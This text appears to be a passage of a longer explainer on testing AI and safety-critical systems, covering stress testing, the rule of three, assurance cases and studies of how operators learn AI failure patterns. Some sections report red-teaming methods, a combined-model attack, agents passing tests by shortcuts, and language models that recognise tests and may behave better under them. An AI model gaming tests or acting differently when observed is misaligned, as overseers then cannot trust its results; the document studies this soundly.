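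Merging the groups can make their descriptions less accurate. In a trial on 961 failures, the researchers removed the rule that kept groups narrow, and the number of groups fell from 505 to 23. One of the 23 contained 650 failures, and descriptions correctly matched new failures 78.0% of the time, down from 91.8%. Writers of training material therefore have to choose which narrow patterns are frequent or serious enough to teach.

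Simpler products may have fewer patterns of failure. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) grouped the failures of a car's voice assistant that ran on GPT-5. A review of 20 tests from each group produced five types of failure, few enough that drivers could learn them. An expert from BMW judged all five realistic. For example, the assistant might ignore part of a request, change something nobody had mentioned, or confirm an action it had not carried out.

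### Searching a simulator for likely failures

When failures are very rare, testers may have no errors to group. They can use adaptive stress testing to search for failures in a simulator. They define what counts as a failure and supply a model of how likely each disturbance is, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another aircraft. An optimisation program then chooses the disturbances step by step, using the results of earlier runs to steer later ones towards failure.

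The program looks for the most likely path to failure because almost any system will fail in strange enough circumstances. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, mention an oncoming car that swerves into the driver's lane at the last moment. If the disturbances at each step are independent, the probability of a whole path is the product of their probabilities. The program therefore tries to maximise

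log p(x₁ | s₁) + log p(x₂ | s₂) + … + log p(x_T | s_T)

among paths that end in failure, where x is the disturbance at each step and s is the state of the simulation. When a run ends safely, the program receives a penalty that grows with the distance from failure. It can therefore learn from near misses before it has found any failure at all.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close and is the successor to TCAS. They counted a near collision as a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The search found failures in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. Random simulation found none in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time.

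In several of the near collisions, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilot took to respond, so an instruction to climb sent the lower aircraft towards the one above. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received the same instruction and gained no vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem, which arises because the aircraft coordinate in pairs.

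The 18% overstates the real risk of collision because the researchers chose encounters that were likely to end badly and then steered them towards collision. In nearly six million simulated encounters without this steering, a later prototype had a near collision about once every 5,700 encounters. A pilot who mistook the 18% for the real risk would trust the system far too little.

Lee and colleagues also compared the two systems by searching for encounters in which one failed and the other did not. From 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X had a near collision, and the reverse search found 39 on which only TCAS had one. ACAS X tends to alert later, which avoids unnecessary alerts but can leave too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. Such a comparison is useful to operators changing systems because it shows where habits from the old system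 may mislead them.

The results depend on the simulator, which modelled perfect sensors and pilots who followed every instruction after a fixed delay. It also left out the early traffic alerts that make sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft less likely in real flight. When a search finds no failure, testers can't tell whether none exists or the program missed one.

Testers also need to know whether any system could have succeeded in a given case. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) uses a separate planning program to check this. Of 10,000 cases in the Lava test environment, 6,938 were impossible. In a collision-avoidance environment, the planner found only 3 impossible cases and ran out of time on 22. A failure in an impossible case may show operators which situations to avoid, but it does not reveal a fault in the system.

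Kochenderfer, who worked on the 2018 study, has since written a textbook with Katz and colleagues, *Algorithms for Validation* (2026), which brings together validation methods from several fields. A talk at JuliaCon (2025), a programming conference, showed how the book's methods can test a system without access to its internal workings, using an encounter between two aircraft as an example.

### Red-teaming and automated auditing

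Nobody has a good probability model of everything that people might type into a language model, so testers can try to provoke bad behaviour directly, which is known as red-teaming. They begin with behaviours they want to rule out, such as revealing private data, then write prompts, read the responses and adjust their approach. In automated auditing, another language model writes the prompts and often a third grades the responses, so testers can make many more attempts. Both methods produce a set of conversations in which the model misbehaved.

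*CART* (2026) compares a program that adapts its prompts with one that replays a stored set. The adaptive program found weaknesses that the stored prompts had missed, especially in models from the DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM families, while Claude remained comparatively robust. A fixed set of prompts can therefore make two models look closer in robustness than they would under persistent attack.

The adaptive program spent most of its tests on badly judged confidence and on invented facts that lead to further errors. The failure rate was highest in a category it tested less, in which models revealed their identity. *CART* warns that the share of tests spent on a problem is not an estimate of how common the problem is in the real world. The failure rate is not an estimate of this either, because the program chose prompts to cause failures. A bank employee who reads loan summaries needs to know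 how often the model misstates ordinary documents, and testers would have to measure that on such documents.

*CART* also gives each model a risk score that accounts for how severe a failure is, how far its effects spread and whether it can be reproduced. This helps separate a frequent nuisance from a rare but serious failure.

### Testing a whole sequence of actions

Testers of an AI agent have to examine the whole sequence of actions and observations that leads to its answer, which Richard and colleagues call a trajectory. The number of possible trajectories grows quickly with the number of steps. An agent that chooses between five actions at each of 20 steps has about 95 trillion. Each step also affects the next, so a small early difference can make two runs of the same task diverge.

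A correct final answer can hide a bad step. Suppose an agent has to count the vehicles in this week's aerial images. It can't open the right folder, so it uses last week's images, which happen to show the same number of vehicles. A test that checks only the count will pass the agent, although the same step may produce a wrong number next week. Richard and colleagues list other failures that appear only in the intermediate steps, such as choosing the wrong tool, acting in the wrong order or causing an irreversible side effect.

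To catch such failures, testers need a standard of correctness for the steps as well as the answer. They can write some standards as rules for a program to check, for example that every counted image must date from this week. A program can also check the order of actions, even when the agent's wording changes from run to run. But many tasks can be done in several acceptable ways, and nobody can write a rule for every judgement an agent makes.

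Testers therefore often ask another language model to grade the trajectory. Richard and colleagues cite one study in which graders that gathered their own evidence came close to human reliability on software tasks. Other studies they cite are less encouraging. In the first benchmark of such graders with expert labels, none did well on every type of task. Rewording the grading instructions without changing their meaning altered the verdicts. Changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised false-positive rates by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues conclude that model graders are better suited to exploration and sorting than to certification.

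Graders also make mistakes on short answers. Wan and Wang reread 71 of their most doubtful recorded failures and confirmed 57 after settling disputes over synonyms, reference answers and format. If a tester reports the other 14 to operators as real failures, the operators may learn to reject correct answers.

Ordinary checking programs can be faulty too. Huang and colleagues first checked whether each new test passed a correct solution and failed an agent that did nothing. Of 1,451 attempts to build a test, 349 failed this check, and a reviewing agent then rejected 638 of those that passed. The most common fault the reviewer found, in 565 attempts, was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the work. In 323 attempts, the checker did not test the result that the task asked for. The reviewer was an AI system, so these counts may contain errors, but they are high enough that testers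 should inspect a sample of both passes and failures by hand.

### What operators need from a search

A search usually ends with a list of failed test cases. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which describes a forerunner of *ProbeAgent* for single answers, criticises methods that accumulate such cases without identifying the recurring patterns behind them. An analyst gains little from hearing that the aid misidentified the lorry in image 417, because image 417 will not come up again. The long-shadow pattern is useful if testers can fill in four details:

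| Detail | Entry for the aerial-image aid |
|---|---|
| Condition | The vehicle is in clear view and casts a shadow longer than itself |
| Form of the error | The aid names a larger vehicle and shows high confidence |
| Frequency | Wrong on 24 of 60 such test images |
| Consequence | The wrong vehicle goes into the report; accepting these answers loses 4 points per image on average |

The analyst has to be able to recognise the condition in which the aid tends to fail before deciding whether to accept its answer. The warning "The aid often misidentifies lorries" may be true, but an analyst who needs the aid to identify a vehicle doesn't yet know whether it is a lorry. A warning about long shadows would be usable, because the analyst can see a shadow in the image. Testers who describe a subgroup of images by the correct answers for them, or by features that only the program can measure, still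 have to find a sign that the operator can see.

Operators who know what form an error takes know what to look for and where. When the car's voice assistant wrongly confirms that it has closed a window, its message looks the same as a correct one, so the driver can catch the error only by looking at the window.

Adaptive stress testing and red-teaming can reveal that a failure is possible and what leads to it. To find out how often it happens, testers need a separate sample of ordinary cases that they did not select for failure. Whether that frequency matters depends on the consequences, because the more harm a wrong answer would do, the more accurate answers should be before analysts accept them.

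## How far test results support claims about the system in use

Operators use a system on cases that nobody tested, so their beliefs about its failures always go beyond the test data. An analyst may correctly believe that the invented aerial-image aid is wrong on about 40% of partly hidden vehicles, but this belief is justified only if testers tried the aid on enough images and there is good reason to think that the images in use resemble those in the test.

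*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter on assessing critical systems, distinguishes the true probability of a dangerous failure, which assessors generally do not know, from the probability they can calculate from the evidence. Assessors therefore cannot directly check how accurate the calculated figure is. Operators have to work with that figure, so they need to know how far the true one might be from it.

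### What a clean test shows

Even if the aid had made no errors in 1,000 tests, its true error rate could be above zero, because a system that seldom fails can easily pass 1,000 tests. Testers can calculate how high the rate could plausibly be.

If a system fails on a fraction p of cases, it passes one randomly chosen test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use the same formula in the form 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability of at least one failure. Testers look for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

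(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes all n tests, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on its true failure rate, a shortcut called the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than 5% of runs of n tests would have no failures. The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero.

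After 1,000 clean tests, the bound on the overall failure rate is 0.3%. But if the testers chose cases at random, they will have tested each particular condition much less often:

| Share of cases in use | Clean tests out of 1,000 | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 20% | 200 | 1.5% |
| 5% | 50 | About 6% |
| 1% | 10 | About 26% |

(With only ten tests the shortcut is too rough, so the last figure comes from the exact formula.)

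A system with no failures in 1,000 tests may still be less safe at dusk than at noon, and an operator who hears only the overall result may not realize this. If dusk makes up 5% of use, about 50 of 1,000 randomly chosen tests will be at dusk, which is too few to rule out a failure rate of 6% there. To rule out a rate above 0.3%, testers need 1,000 tests at dusk with no failures. Getting that many by random choice would take about 20,000 tests, so choosing dusk cases on purpose takes far fewer tests.

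The rule also requires independent tests. A thousand video frames of the same lorry amount to little more than one test, because whatever makes the aid right or wrong on one frame probably affects the next.

### When the tests find errors

In the invented test, the aid was wrong on 40 of 100 partly hidden vehicles. The 95% confidence interval for its true error rate on such vehicles is about 30% to 50%. If testers repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

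The interval is 20 percentage points wide, which is narrow enough for the analyst's decision. Accepting the aid's answers is worthwhile only if fewer than 20% of them are wrong, and the lowest error rate in the interval is 30%. The analyst should therefore check these images by hand.

A result closer to the 80% threshold would have been inconclusive. If the aid had been right on 85 of the 100 images, the interval for its accuracy would have run from about 77% to 91%, which includes the threshold. At that accuracy, testers would have needed about 250 images to be confident that accepting the aid's answers was worthwhile.

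These intervals are valid only if the testers chose the subgroup before looking at the errors. For the long-shadow pattern, they should therefore calculate the interval only from the repeat count on new images.

### Failures too rare to count

Under the rule of three, showing that a failure is very rare takes an enormous number of tests. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers in the United States (cited in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*). The rule of three gives the same figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million.

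A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the upper bound on the failure rate after one failure is about 4.7 divided by the number of miles driven. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

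Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), agrees with this conclusion but notes that the calculation assumes that neither the system nor its pattern of use changes. A company that updates its software halfway through testing therefore needs a further argument to combine the miles from both versions.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) had already made a similar case about critical software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They cite a requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. They do not consider this excessive, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

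They then consider an observer who starts with no opinion about how reliable a program is. If the program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. The observer would need to see a billion hours without failure to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a billion more. An observer who begins with strong and well-founded confidence needs fewer hours, but most of the assurance then comes from that confidence rather than the test.

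Fixing the faults that tests reveal improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In one command-and-control program that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Tests tend to reveal the faults that cause frequent failures early, so the remaining faults are those that rarely cause failures.

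Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion by calculating how long testing would take. If a system should have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, engineers testing one copy until its first failure would wait 1,141,550 years on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Testing faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs infrequently in use. At a tenth of a second per test, a system that receives one input a month would need 16 days of testing, but flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so testing them at that speed would save no time.

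A computer could run the aerial-image aid on thousands of images in an hour, so the aid is closer to the slow systems in this respect. But someone also has to work out the right answer for each image, and Butler and Finelli point out that checking answers can take longer than producing them.

Numerical testing still has some use. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding level, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely low failure rates. Littlewood, in *The Problems of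 Assessing Software Reliability*, describes the reliability levels that engineers can justify scientifically as relatively modest.

A few hundred images can show whether the aid is right more than 80% of the time. The claim that an autopilot will practically never steer into the ground is much stronger, and clean tests alone don't justify an operator in believing it, even if it happens to be true.

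### Assurance cases

When counting test results is not enough, testers need other kinds of evidence and an explanation of how all the evidence, including the test results, supports the claims about the system in use. They can set this out in an assurance case.

A short assurance case for the aerial-image aid might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | On summer images in which nothing hides the vehicle, the aid is right more than 80% of the time, so analysts can accept its answers |
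| Evidence | The aid was right on 840 of 900 such images; the 95% interval for its accuracy is about 91% to 95% |
| Argument | Testers drew the images at random from flights over the region where analysts will use the aid; the camera and software are the same; in a trial, analysts could tell whether something hid part of a vehicle |
| Known doubts | Errors may cluster on vehicles with long shadows; new kinds of netting may be harder to notice |
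| Expiry | The claim lapses at the first snow, when the camera or software changes, or after 12 months |

The trial with analysts belongs in the case because the claim depends on what they can see. If they mistake partly hidden vehicles for fully visible ones, they will accept answers that the evidence does not cover.

A mistake in the argument can undermine the claim even when the evidence is accurate. Suppose a reviewer learns that the testers took all 900 images over flat farmland, though analysts will also use the aid over towns. The aid was still right on 840 of the 900, but that result does not support the claim about towns. A National Academies report on dependable software recommends stating claims about dependability explicitly and giving more prominence to such assumptions about the environment.

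The same report warns that an organisation with the very best development process can still produce seriously flawed software, so a supplier's good record is only weak evidence about its next product. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous projects, and an observer had no opinion about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes in eight projects, the next product still has a 10% chance of falling short.

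### How AI agents weaken the argument

The aerial-image aid takes one image and gives one answer, so its tests resemble its use fairly closely. But an AI agent may choose its own sources, call on other agents and remember earlier work. In August 2026, Richard and colleagues examined how much confidence existing test methods can justify when armed forces use such agents for command and control, which includes planning operations and directing forces.

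They screened 26 public documents, mainly from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They also interviewed a dozen experts. They then asked what the test methods take for granted about the system under test, and identified eight assumptions that agents weaken:

| Assumption behind the tests | Why agents weaken it |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one | An agent combines actions in new ways, and two plans that look alike may have very different consequences |
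| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | An agent chooses which sources to consult while it works |
| The system's connections stay the same | Tools, databases and other agents may join after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Early differences affect later steps, and memory can link one run to the next |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Stored memories can alter behaviour while the software version stays the same |
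| The goal stays fixed | An agent may reorder its priorities as events unfold |
| Parts behave together as they did alone | One agent's free-form output becomes another agent's input |
| An operator can supervise the system | The operator may lack an accurate picture of the agent, or the time to step in |

The paper uses an invented scenario to show how sampling can mislead. An agent proposes moving two military units. Moving the first, a maintenance unit, would do little harm, but moving the second would expose the main force when it is most vulnerable. A tester who treats both as "unit reassignments" might check only the maintenance unit's move.

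In another scenario, the test evidence goes out of date. An agent keeps a picture of the sea around a group of ships and passes it from one watch to the next. Over time it stores its own inferences alongside observations without labeling them, so the officer who takes over cannot tell the two apart. The agent also no longer behaves quite as it did in the tests, but because nobody has changed the software, current practice does not call for a new test.

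Memory also undermines the rule of three. If an agent carries information from one run to the next, testers may learn much less from 1,000 clean runs than from 1,000 independent tests. Testing agents or models separately can also miss failures that occur when they are combined. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone.

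One analysis concludes that agents weaken the argument linking test evidence to claims about the system in use more than they weaken the evidence or the claims themselves. A test report can be accurate and meet every procedural requirement, yet give little reason to expect the same behaviour in use. This conclusion comes from comparing the properties of agents with the test methods, not from testing agents in military operations. The analysis also covered only public documents, so classified programmes may already have dealt with some of the gaps.

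### Narrower claims that expire

In the view of Richard and colleagues, the public record cannot support a broad claim about how a whole agent system will behave. They think four kinds of narrower claim could still stand, if the methods behind them mature:

- The agent is fit for one stated role under stated conditions, such as suggesting supply routes in a particular region. The idea comes from self-driving cars, but an enemy who is trying to create unexpected conditions makes them harder to state in advance than types of road or weather.
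- Testers can recognise an unsafe or invalid plan from the agent's steps, even if its final answer looks acceptable.
- A separate program checks high-consequence actions against written rules before the agent can carry them out. This works for a rule such as "no unit moves without an officer's approval", but not for a goal as vague as "support the main force".
- The agent's results vary from run to run only within a measured range. Testers run the same task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory, and record how much the results differ.

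An operator can use a narrow claim more easily than a general assurance that the agent is reliable. An officer who knows that the agent is approved only for supply routes in one region also knows when to stop relying on it.

Some evidence can come only from use, so Richard and colleagues treat approval as a decision that the responsible authority has to keep renewing. They propose setting conditions under which evidence expires and making someone responsible for the uncertainty that remains. Adding an agent to a team, for instance, would reopen approval of the whole team. A measured change in behaviour could also reopen it, even if nobody had declared a software change, but this requires monitoring after release.

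To measure such changes, testers could keep a frozen copy of the approved agent and occasionally give it the same inputs as the one in service. If their outputs diverge, the working agent's accumulated memory may be the cause. Nobody has established how large a change should trigger a new test. A 12-month expiry date is easier to apply, but an agent could change in its first week or remain stable for years.

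Richard and colleagues leave only one assumption, supervision by an operator, almost entirely for later research to re-establish. Assessing supervision would require experiments with people, which their practices do not include, and a stable measure of the agent's performance against which to judge an operator's reliance on it. They write that until researchers develop criteria for this assessment, a promise of human oversight rests on an operator being present and not on evidence that the oversight works.

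### When use differs from the test

The aid's subgroup figures still apply when the mix of familiar conditions changes, as it does over woodland, but testers have no figure for a new condition such as snow. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that engineers could not predict a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another, because they had no way to measure how demanding an environment was.

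Even a small untested share of use can limit what a large number of clean tests shows about a system's overall failure rate. Suppose 1,000 clean tests cover conditions that make up 95% of use, and nobody has tested the other 5%. The tests put a bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate in the tested conditions. In the worst case, the system always fails in the untested conditions, so the bound on its overall failure rate is 0.95 × 0.3% + 5%, or about 5.3%. Another 10,000 clean tests under the tested conditions would lower that bound only to about 5%.

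For some language models, being tested may itself affect the result. Nolan (2025), in *'I think you're testing me'*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) described a similar pattern. Mowshowitz (2026) relates in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

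Signs that a model recognises a test do not alone prove that the results are misleading, because the model may behave the same way in use. But if it behaves better when it recognises a test, operators can learn little from a clean result about how it behaves in real work. More tests of the same kind would not help, because the model would recognise those too.

Testers could remove obvious clues, for example by using records of real tasks instead of invented ones. They could also compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it does not, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Mowshowitz believes that GPT-6 Astra already did this, and expects later versions always to recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course. His forecast may be wrong, but it is a reason not to treat a model's failure to mention a test as evidence that it took the test for real work.

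In September 2026, OpenAI added a clarification to *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Readers should weigh that absence together with the failures that remain, the signs that the model recognizes tests, and the limits of monitoring. Operator training should include the same qualification. For example, if an agent deleted no files without permission in 500 tests, the training can report that result, but saying that the agent does not delete files without permission requires an argument that it behaves the same way outside tests.

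### Confirmation bias and recorded doubts

One objection to assurance cases is that they invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion you already favour. The team starts by claiming that the system is acceptable and then gathers support for that claim. A developer with a deadline may include the 840 correct answers on clear images and never ask what the 60 errors have in common. The finished case can look thorough because every claim has evidence beside it, even if it omits failures that nobody looked for.

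The objection is serious, because much of an assurance case is judgement. Littlewood and Strigini observed that people who argue for very high reliability usually combine different kinds of evidence informally, and often unconvincingly. They also found little evidence to support many strong claims for particular software development methods.

But a team that writes no assurance case still has to decide whether its tests apply to real use, and its unwritten reasoning can be just as biased. If the argument is written down, other people can at least challenge it. For example, an independent reviewer can ask why the test included no towns, or whether analysts really notice netting.

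Reviewers who see only the finished document can find weak reasoning but may miss results that the team left out. Reviewers need the raw results and the freedom to run their own tests, and their job should be to look for conditions under which the claim fails. Reviewers whom the developer chooses and pays may share its hopes for the system.

Teams can also record their doubts in the case. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue for a formal treatment of how much confidence a claim deserves, because assessors can rarely be certain that a claim about safety or reliability is true. Expert judgement will still play a part. A reviewer can challenge a stated doubt more easily than a hidden one, although a biased team may still underestimate its doubts.

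Recorded doubts can also change what operators should do. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the aid is wrong on no more than 10% of snowy images, and cautiously assumes that the aid is always wrong in snow if this belief is mistaken. The chance of a wrong answer is then at most 0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 10%, or 14.5%, and analysts can accept the aid's answers because the figure is below 20%. If the assessor is only 85% sure, the same calculation gives 23.5%, and analysts should check snowy images by hand until testers have collected enough of them to reduce the doubt.

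## Which failure patterns people can learn

Analysts can easily remember to check any image where the vehicle is partly hidden, but they could not remember a list of hundreds of unrelated images that the invented aid got wrong. Many real patterns fall between these extremes, and experiments have tested which of them people can learn from experience.

### A game with an unreliable adviser

The 4 and 16 points in the aerial-image example come from a game that Bansal and colleagues ran in 2019 on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Players decided whether each object on an assembly line was defective. An AI adviser called Marvin recommended an answer, and players could accept it or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one lost 16. Pressing the button earned nothing, like checking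 by hand in the aerial-image example. Players saw the result after every choice.

The researchers made the rule for defects random, so players could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin was wrong. They hired 25 workers for each version of the game, paid them an average of $20 an hour, and excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to filter out people who weren't trying. This may also have excluded people who tried but failed to learn, so the results may make learning look easier than it is.

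On average, the remaining players came closer to the best possible score as the game went on. Their scores depended partly on parsimony, the simplicity of the rule that describes the errors. Players scored higher when Marvin was wrong about one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it was wrong about two, such as red squares and small circles. Among rules with a single combination, scores rose when the combination named more features, even though this made the rule longer. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific. For example, "small red circles" covers fewer objects than "circles".

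Scores generally fell as the number of visible features rose. If objects differ in three features with two values each, there are 12 possible rules that name two values, such as "small and red". With ten such features, there are 180. A player who sees Marvin fail on an object has to work out which of the object's features mattered, and each extra feature adds more possibilities.

The researchers also varied stochasticity, the extent to which errors depart from the rule by chance. In the cleanest version, Marvin was wrong about every object that fitted the rule and right about all the others. In two noisier versions, it was still right about all the others, but was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule in one version and 70% in the other. This made learning harder, but the share of players who chose the best action still rose over time. In the noisiest version, Marvin was wrong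 about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that did not, and the share stayed close to half and rose very little.

Noise on both sides of the boundary makes it hard to correct a mistaken belief. If Marvin fails on an object that the player expected it to get right, the player's rule may be wrong, or the error may be due to chance. Players may also have stopped looking for the rule because finding it would have earned them little more. Outside the rule, Marvin was right 85% of the time, so accepting its answers earned an average of only 20 × 0.85 − 16 = 1 cent, and players who computed everything gave up very little.

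Real systems are usually noisy too. Bansal and colleagues note that cases that look identical to the operator can have different results. The aerial-image aid is wrong on 40% of partly hidden vehicles and about 7% of those in clear view, so it is often right on the first group and sometimes wrong on the second. An analyst might therefore struggle to discover this pattern from experience, although a written description could state it in one sentence.

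### Rules that are too narrow or too broad

Bansal and colleagues followed one worker through a version of the game in which Marvin was always wrong about small circles. After an early loss, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles. The worker then lost money on small blue circles more than once before learning to override Marvin on those too. After another mistake on a small red circle, the worker finally treated all small circles alike, whatever their colour. Most of the worker's wrong decisions came before round 45.

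The belief that Marvin fails on small red circles is over-fitted, because it leaves out some of the cases in which Marvin fails. The belief that Marvin fails on all small shapes would be over-general, because it includes cases in which Marvin is right. A belief can also be both. Someone who believes Marvin fails on everything red will check large red squares unnecessarily and still accept wrong answers on small blue circles.

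At these payoffs, an over-fitted model costs more per misjudged object than one that is too broad. The player loses 16 cents on each error they fail to expect, but gives up only 4 cents on each right answer they check needlessly. So an operator who has seen a few failures and is unsure how far the pattern extends should start with the broader rule and narrow it as evidence comes in.

### A pattern that most users missed

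In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research. Volunteers watch videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood is flowing or has stalled. The players first judged 60 videos alone, then 80 more with recommendations from a simulated AI assistant. They saw the correct answers for the first 40 of those 80.

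The assistant was right 75% of the time for everyone, making ten errors in each set of 40 videos, but the researchers varied the kinds of error between three groups. For one group, the errors were split evenly between missed stalls and false stalls, in which the assistant recommended "stalled" for a flowing vessel. Nine of the ten errors were missed stalls for the second group and false stalls for the third.

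Afterwards, 72% of users said they didn't know, or were unsure whether they knew, what types of errors the assistant was making. In the two groups with lopsided errors, 33 people answered a question about which kind of video the assistant got wrong more often. Nine chose the right kind, 21 thought the errors were evenly split, and three chose the wrong kind.

The rule these users missed was short. In the group with false stalls, the assistant recommended "stalled" for 28 of every 40 videos and was wrong on nine of them (32%). It recommended "flowing" for the other 12 and was wrong on one (8%). A user could have looked twice whenever the assistant recommended "stalled". But the rule was noisy for both recommendations, as in the hardest version of the Marvin game, and users saw the correct answers for only 40 videos. The worker in the Marvin game needed about 40 rounds to learn a rule without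 noise.

Users still caught many of the assistant's errors. The group with false stalls rejected about 68% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 48% in the group with missed stalls. The likely reason is that false stalls are flowing vessels, which users were better at recognizing. Working alone, they correctly identified 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalled ones. The most accurate users rejected 80% of wrong recommendations and the least accurate only 36%, although the top group had only nine people. Operators can therefore catch errors without knowing the system's error boundary if they are good at judging the cases where the system is weak. Operators who can't judge a case themselves have to rely on their mental model of the system.

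### A failure that players learned to avoid

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which people learned how an AI failed, but only with help. The experiment was part of a programme on explainable AI run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. People played a small battle in the video game StarCraft 2 and could hand some of the work to an AI helper. The researchers had deliberately built failures into the helper, called seeded failures. In certain situations, it stopped attacking and simply moved towards the enemy, for example when an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers.

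Players first used the helper without any explanation of its behaviour, and the researchers found no evidence that the players' mental models or results improved significantly. The players then had a guided tutorial and studied replays that showed which factors had led to the helper's actions. After that, they made better choices about when to use it. Many also positioned their own soldiers to draw enemies out of the bottom left quarter to prevent the failure. An operator who understands the cause of a failure can sometimes prevent it, which is more useful than knowing when to check.

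The rule about the quarter and the odd number may have been harder to learn unaided than the Marvin results suggest for a rule with only two conditions and no noise. The battle was fast and had many more visible features than Marvin's objects, including the position, health and number of every unit. The rule's conditions were also arbitrary, and few people would think to test whether an odd number of soldiers matters.

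The players' expectations also hindered them. Each had spent 50 to 100 hours on StarCraft 2, whose built-in AI opponents rarely fail badly. Some dismissed the helper as terrible after seeing a few failures. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail in that way. Many described the helper as if it were a person, saying, for example, that it was scared of big enemies. Druce and colleagues found such beliefs surprisingly persistent, though clear contrasts between good and bad performance helped correct them.

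Some systems may have no failure pattern to learn. The same team had earlier trained an AI program to play Amidar, a 1980s arcade game. It played about as well as a human, but its score fell sharply when the researchers removed enemies or marked parts of the board as already visited. They concluded that it had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no general rule for choosing moves. An operator could learn at most that such a program shouldn't be trusted in unfamiliar conditions.

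### Guessing from one answer to the next

People use language models for many kinds of work, so they often have to guess from a model's past answers how it will do on a new task. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that a model can be very good on average and still hard to use productively if its reliability varies from task to task in ways users can't infer.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make these guesses. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples from 79 kinds of task. For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes were regular enough for a program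 to predict. The program's predictions suggest that people revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

These guesses affect how well a model performs in use, because people choose which questions to give it. Vafa and colleagues write this performance as

Σ h(x | f) t(x, f(x))

where f is the model, h(x | f) is the share of its questions that are question x, and t is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A better model can score lower on this measure if it leads people to give it the wrong questions.

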